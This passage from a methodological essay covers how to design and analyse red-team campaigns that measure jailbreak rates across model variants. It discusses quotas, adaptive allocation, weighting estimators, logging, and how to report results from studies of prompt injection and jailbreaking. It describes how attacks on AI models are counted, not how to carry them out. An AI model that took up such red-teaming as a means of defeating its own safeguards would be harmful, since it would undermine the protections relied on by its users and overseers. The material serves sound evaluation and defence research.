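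Even without zeros, a small pilot can lead to a worse allocation than an equal split. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that compare two groups with normally distributed outcomes. With a pilot of 20 people in total, Neyman allocation was worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the groups' standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. The ratio for A and B is 1.22, so if the result carries over, a team comparing those two would do better to skip the pilot and split attempts equally. Cai and Rafi also show that the range is wider when extreme outcomes are rare but large, much like successes on a resistant variant.

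Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, offer a better version. They begin with an equal pilot and use a hierarchical model to estimate each task's variance, so a task with no successes still gets more attempts. The final estimate is

$w \times$ (average from the pilot) $+\ (1-w) \times$ (average from the second stage)

with $w$ chosen before the evaluation starts. Each stage is unbiased on its own, so the combination is too. Dividing each variant's total successes by its total attempts would not be, because the pilot's results would then affect how much the pilot counts.

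Across 107 combinations of models and benchmarks, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 attempts per task and 33.6% with 64, compared with equal effort. The benchmarks were mostly science, mathematics and coding questions, and many mix tasks that a model almost always gets right with others that are hard for it. The gain is much smaller for A to D, where a pilot of 100 attempts per variant followed by a perfectly allocated second stage would have a standard error of 0.81 points, compared with 0.87 for an equal split. We would split the attempts equally when there are only a handful of variants and the target is the equal-variant rate.

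### A quota first, then free exploration

Red teams usually want both a rate and a list of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues treat these as separate purposes, and a campaign can give each its own phase. In the first phase, testers make a fixed number of attempts on every variant, and only these attempts count towards the rate. In the second, they attack whatever they like, and the team reports what they find without counting it towards the rate.

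For example, 24 testers could each make ten attempts on each of variants A to D. Four variants can be arranged in 24 orders, so each tester can be randomly assigned a different order. This takes 960 attempts, 240 per variant, and leaves 590 for exploration. If attempts are independent, the equal-variant rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in the original campaign, which used all 1,550 attempts.

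Random assignment separates the variants' vulnerability from the testers' skill and experience. If testers chose for themselves, the best ones might choose D, making it look more vulnerable than it is. When everyone attacks every variant, skill affects all four rates, and the random order gives each variant an equal share of fresh and practised testers. A team too large or too busy for this can assign each person to one or two variants at random, with equal numbers on each.

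Testers will still carry tricks from one variant to the next, and a trick learned on D may help more on A than one learned on A helps on D. The analyst can check for this by looking only at the variant each tester attacked first. In the example, that leaves 60 attempts per variant, enough to detect only a large effect.

Assigning variants is not enough if red-teamers can choose how many attempts to make. Workers in *IH-Challenge* had assigned targets but decided how long to keep trying, and they averaged 33 attempts per task on the original model, 52 on the hardened one and 43 on the hardened one with a monitor. The payment scheme encouraged persistence on hard targets because everyone who broke a given combination of system and task shared its bounty, usually $510, so fewer winners meant larger shares. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes the number of attempts depend on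 how vulnerable each variant is.

The quota should also be a number of attempts, not successes. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a campaign in which 40 red-teamers had to find 20 working prompts at each of five settings for how long OpenAI's o1-preview could reason. The paper reports the average number of attempts per success, which is a reasonable measure for this design. But the design doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a very resistant variant could use up the whole budget before its twentieth success.

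The team has to decide what testers do after a success. If the team is measuring success within ten attempts, testers can stop, because later attempts would not change the result. If it is measuring the success rate per attempt, testers should complete the quota, and the team should specify whether they may reuse the prompt that just worked, since reuse would turn one discovery into several successes.

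### Letting software choose the next variant

Some teams will want to shift effort during the campaign as results come in. They can still estimate the rates if software picks the variant for each attempt at random and records the probabilities it used. Let $e_t$ be the probability of choosing variant $i$ for attempt $t$, given everything in the log so far. With $T$ attempts in the whole campaign, the inverse-probability estimate of $p_i$ is

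$\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t\,\text{on variant}\,i}\dfrac{y_t}{e_t}$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An attempt that had a 5% chance of going to D stands for 20 attempts. These weights differ from one over the number of attempts, because the software fixes each probability before seeing the result.

The estimate is unbiased but can be very unstable. Suppose the software chooses D with probability 25% for the first 500 attempts and 5% for the next 500. A success on D in the first half adds 0.4 percentage points to D's estimated rate, and a success in the second half adds 2 points, which equals D's true rate.

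Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, found a way to tame these weights. The analyst first gives every attempt in the campaign a score:

- for an attempt on variant $i$, the score is $\hat m_t + (y_t-\hat m_t)/e_t$
- for an attempt on any other variant, it is $\hat m_t$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a guess at variant $i$'s jailbreak rate based on earlier attempts. A poor guess doesn't cause bias, because it cancels out on average. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports that adding such a term gives substantially shorter confidence intervals than inverse-probability weights alone.

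The analyst then averages the scores with weights proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$, so attempts made when variant $i$ was unlikely to be chosen count for less. This weighting makes each attempt contribute the same variance and makes the usual normal interval valid in long campaigns, but it adds a small bias that disappears as attempts accumulate. In the example with D, the standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.2. The simple success rate would have a standard error of about 1.1, but it would be biased if results had triggered the change in probabilities. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, the simple rate often had the smaller average squared error, but its ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value far too often when the options were similar.

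Three conditions limit the method. The assignment probabilities must be known, so an analyst can't apply it to a log in which people chose variants freely. Those probabilities must not fall towards zero too quickly, so a team should probably set a floor such as 5%. Each variant's success rate must also stay constant, which rules out testers who improve with practice. The method therefore suits automated attackers better than people. Hadad and colleagues got good results with only about 50 observations on the least-used option, but their outcomes were continuous. Fifty attempts on D would yield about one success, which is too few for an interval based on the normal approximation.

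### Whether quotas waste expert time

The objection to quotas is that they make skilled people keep attacking variants they already know how to break or have no hope of breaking. Good evidence supports this objection when the aim is to find failures. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), with 50 trials from a set of 824, the best adaptive method found 3.46 times as much failure, weighted by impact, as equal allocation. Even with 700 trials, equal allocation found only 81 to 82% of what was possible, while the adaptive methods found nearly everything.

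Expert time is also expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven expert red-teamers worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model, so each submission cost about $7 and each successful one about $52. At $7 an attempt, the first phase of the two-phase design would cost roughly $6,600.

However, the quota phase also finds failures. At the example's true rates, its 960 attempts would produce about 161 successes, twice the original campaign's 80. Most would be on A and B and only about five on D, so a team that mainly wants to break D would have some reason to object. If the team spent all 590 exploratory attempts on D, it could expect another twelve successes there, for a total of 17 instead of the original campaign's 20.

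Automation may make the objection less important. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model from OpenAI had a much higher success rate than human red-teamers when it wrote new attacks for scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, though according to the paper this doesn't make it better than people at everything. A model like this could fill the quotas while experts explore, but the resulting rate would apply to that attacker, not to a human one. Automation also doesn't guarantee equal effort. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the attacker worked through ten tasks, carried lessons from one to another and chose which to attack next.

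We think a quota is worth the effort only if someone will use the rate, for instance to compare releases or decide whether a mitigation worked. A team that only wants to find failures to fix should skip the quota and should not publish an overall rate.

### What to log

Several of the earlier analyses were impossible for published campaigns because the order of attempts or the reasons for stopping were missing. Recording both during a campaign takes little effort.

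| Record | What the analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Time and order of every attempt | Detecting learning and stopping on success |
| Tester | Error bars, and checking the effect of heavy users |
| Variant, with exact version and settings | Keeping an updated model separate from the old one |
| Goal | Standardising to a common mix |
| Phase, and planned budget or assignment probability | Separating planned effort from later choices |
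| Judge's verdict, and any human correction | Estimating error rates for each variant |
| Reason for stopping | Telling success from discouragement, a completed quota or an outage |

The reason testing stopped is the item teams most often omit and the hardest to reconstruct. Talokar and colleagues record where each automated run ended and whether a success ended it. For human testers, a short menu at the end of each session would be enough: succeeded, reached the quota, ran out of ideas, moved to another target, or had a technical problem.

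Effort is also hard to measure after a campaign ends. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated total red-teaming hours by dividing time into blocks and counting those in which a participant sent queries. It chose the block length to match the hours that some participants had reported in a survey, and warns that they may have overstated those hours. A timer in the testing interface would have given a better figure.

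### From cause and target to estimator

An analyst with a finished log can work through these steps in order.

1. Write down the target: which variants, what weights, what mix of goals, and whether the rate is per attempt or within $k$ attempts.
2. Find out why attempts were unequal, starting with any written plan and then looking at the order of attempts and how sessions ended.
3. Estimate each variant's rate with the method for that cause in the table below.
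4. Average the variants' rates using the weights from the first step.
5. Calculate error bars for the claim, treating the variants as fixed or as a sample, and resampling testers if there are enough of them.
6. Repeat the calculation with the most plausible alternative cause or weights, and report both results if they differ much.

| Cause of unequal attempts | Rate per attempt | Success within $k$ attempts |
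|---|---|---|
| Budgets fixed in advance | Successes divided by attempts | Counting combinations, separately for each goal |
| Stopping on results, with a constant chance of success | Pool sessions by similar testers on similar goals, or use an exact correction if the rule is known | Kaplan-Meier |
| Testers learning or giving up | First attempts only | Kaplan-Meier, with limits for those who quit |
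| Software choosing with recorded probabilities | Scores weighted by $\sqrt{e_t}$ | The same, with whole sessions in place of attempts |
| Information missing from the log | Planned attempts only | Planned sessions only |

If several causes apply, the analyst should use the method for the most troublesome one, which is usually the lowest applicable row, not counting software allocation. If the last row applies and there was no plan, no method here can correct the overall rate. The analyst should instead report each variant's successes and attempts separately and explain how testers chose their targets.

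### What to report

Kahan and colleagues' framework for cluster-randomised trials is a useful model for reports. Under it, trialists specify the weights, define the population of clusters, and say how they handle events that occur after the trial begins, such as two hospitals merging. In a red-team campaign, the equivalent events are outages, late additions and model updates. Trialists also state and justify the assumptions behind their estimate, and test how much the result depends on them. Chouldechova and colleagues would add the judge's error rates for each target system.

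Reports should also give more than one rate, because any single rate can mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of behaviours that participants elicited at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 17 times Claude Opus 4.5's on the first measure, but less than three times on the second (100% against 35.1%).

Each rate also needs a one-line formula so that readers know how it was calculated. *IH-Challenge* reports success rates of 36.2% per task and 1.5% per attempt for the original model. But dividing 36.2% by the average of 32.84 attempts gives 1.1%, not 1.5%, and the same division for the hardened model gives 0.2%, not the published 0.4%. The published figures may be averages of each task's own rate, which would be too high if workers stopped on success, or workers may have succeeded more than once on some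 tasks.

For the example campaign, assuming that planners fixed the budgets in advance, that all attempts pursued one goal and that a person confirmed every success, the results paragraph might read:

> Testers made 50, 100, 400 and 1,000 attempts on variants A, B, C and D. We set these budgets before testing and gave more attempts to variants we expected to be resistant. Testers succeeded 20 times on each variant, for rates of 40%, 20%, 5% and 2%. The average jailbreak rate was 16.8% (95% interval 12.8% to 20.7%) with variants weighted equally and 4.8% (3.8% to 5.8%) with variants weighted by share of users. The highest rate, 40% on A, had an interval of 26% to 55%. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was over 99% on A and 18% on D, and averaged 62% over the four variants. Across all 1,550 attempts, 5.2% succeeded, but this figure depends on our budgets and is not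 comparable with those from other campaigns. The intervals describe these four variants only and assume independent attempts, so they are probably too narrow if testers differed in skill.

If the testers had instead stopped at the twentieth success on each variant, the second sentence would have to include that stopping rule, and the equal-variant rate would be 16.2% after Haldane's correction.
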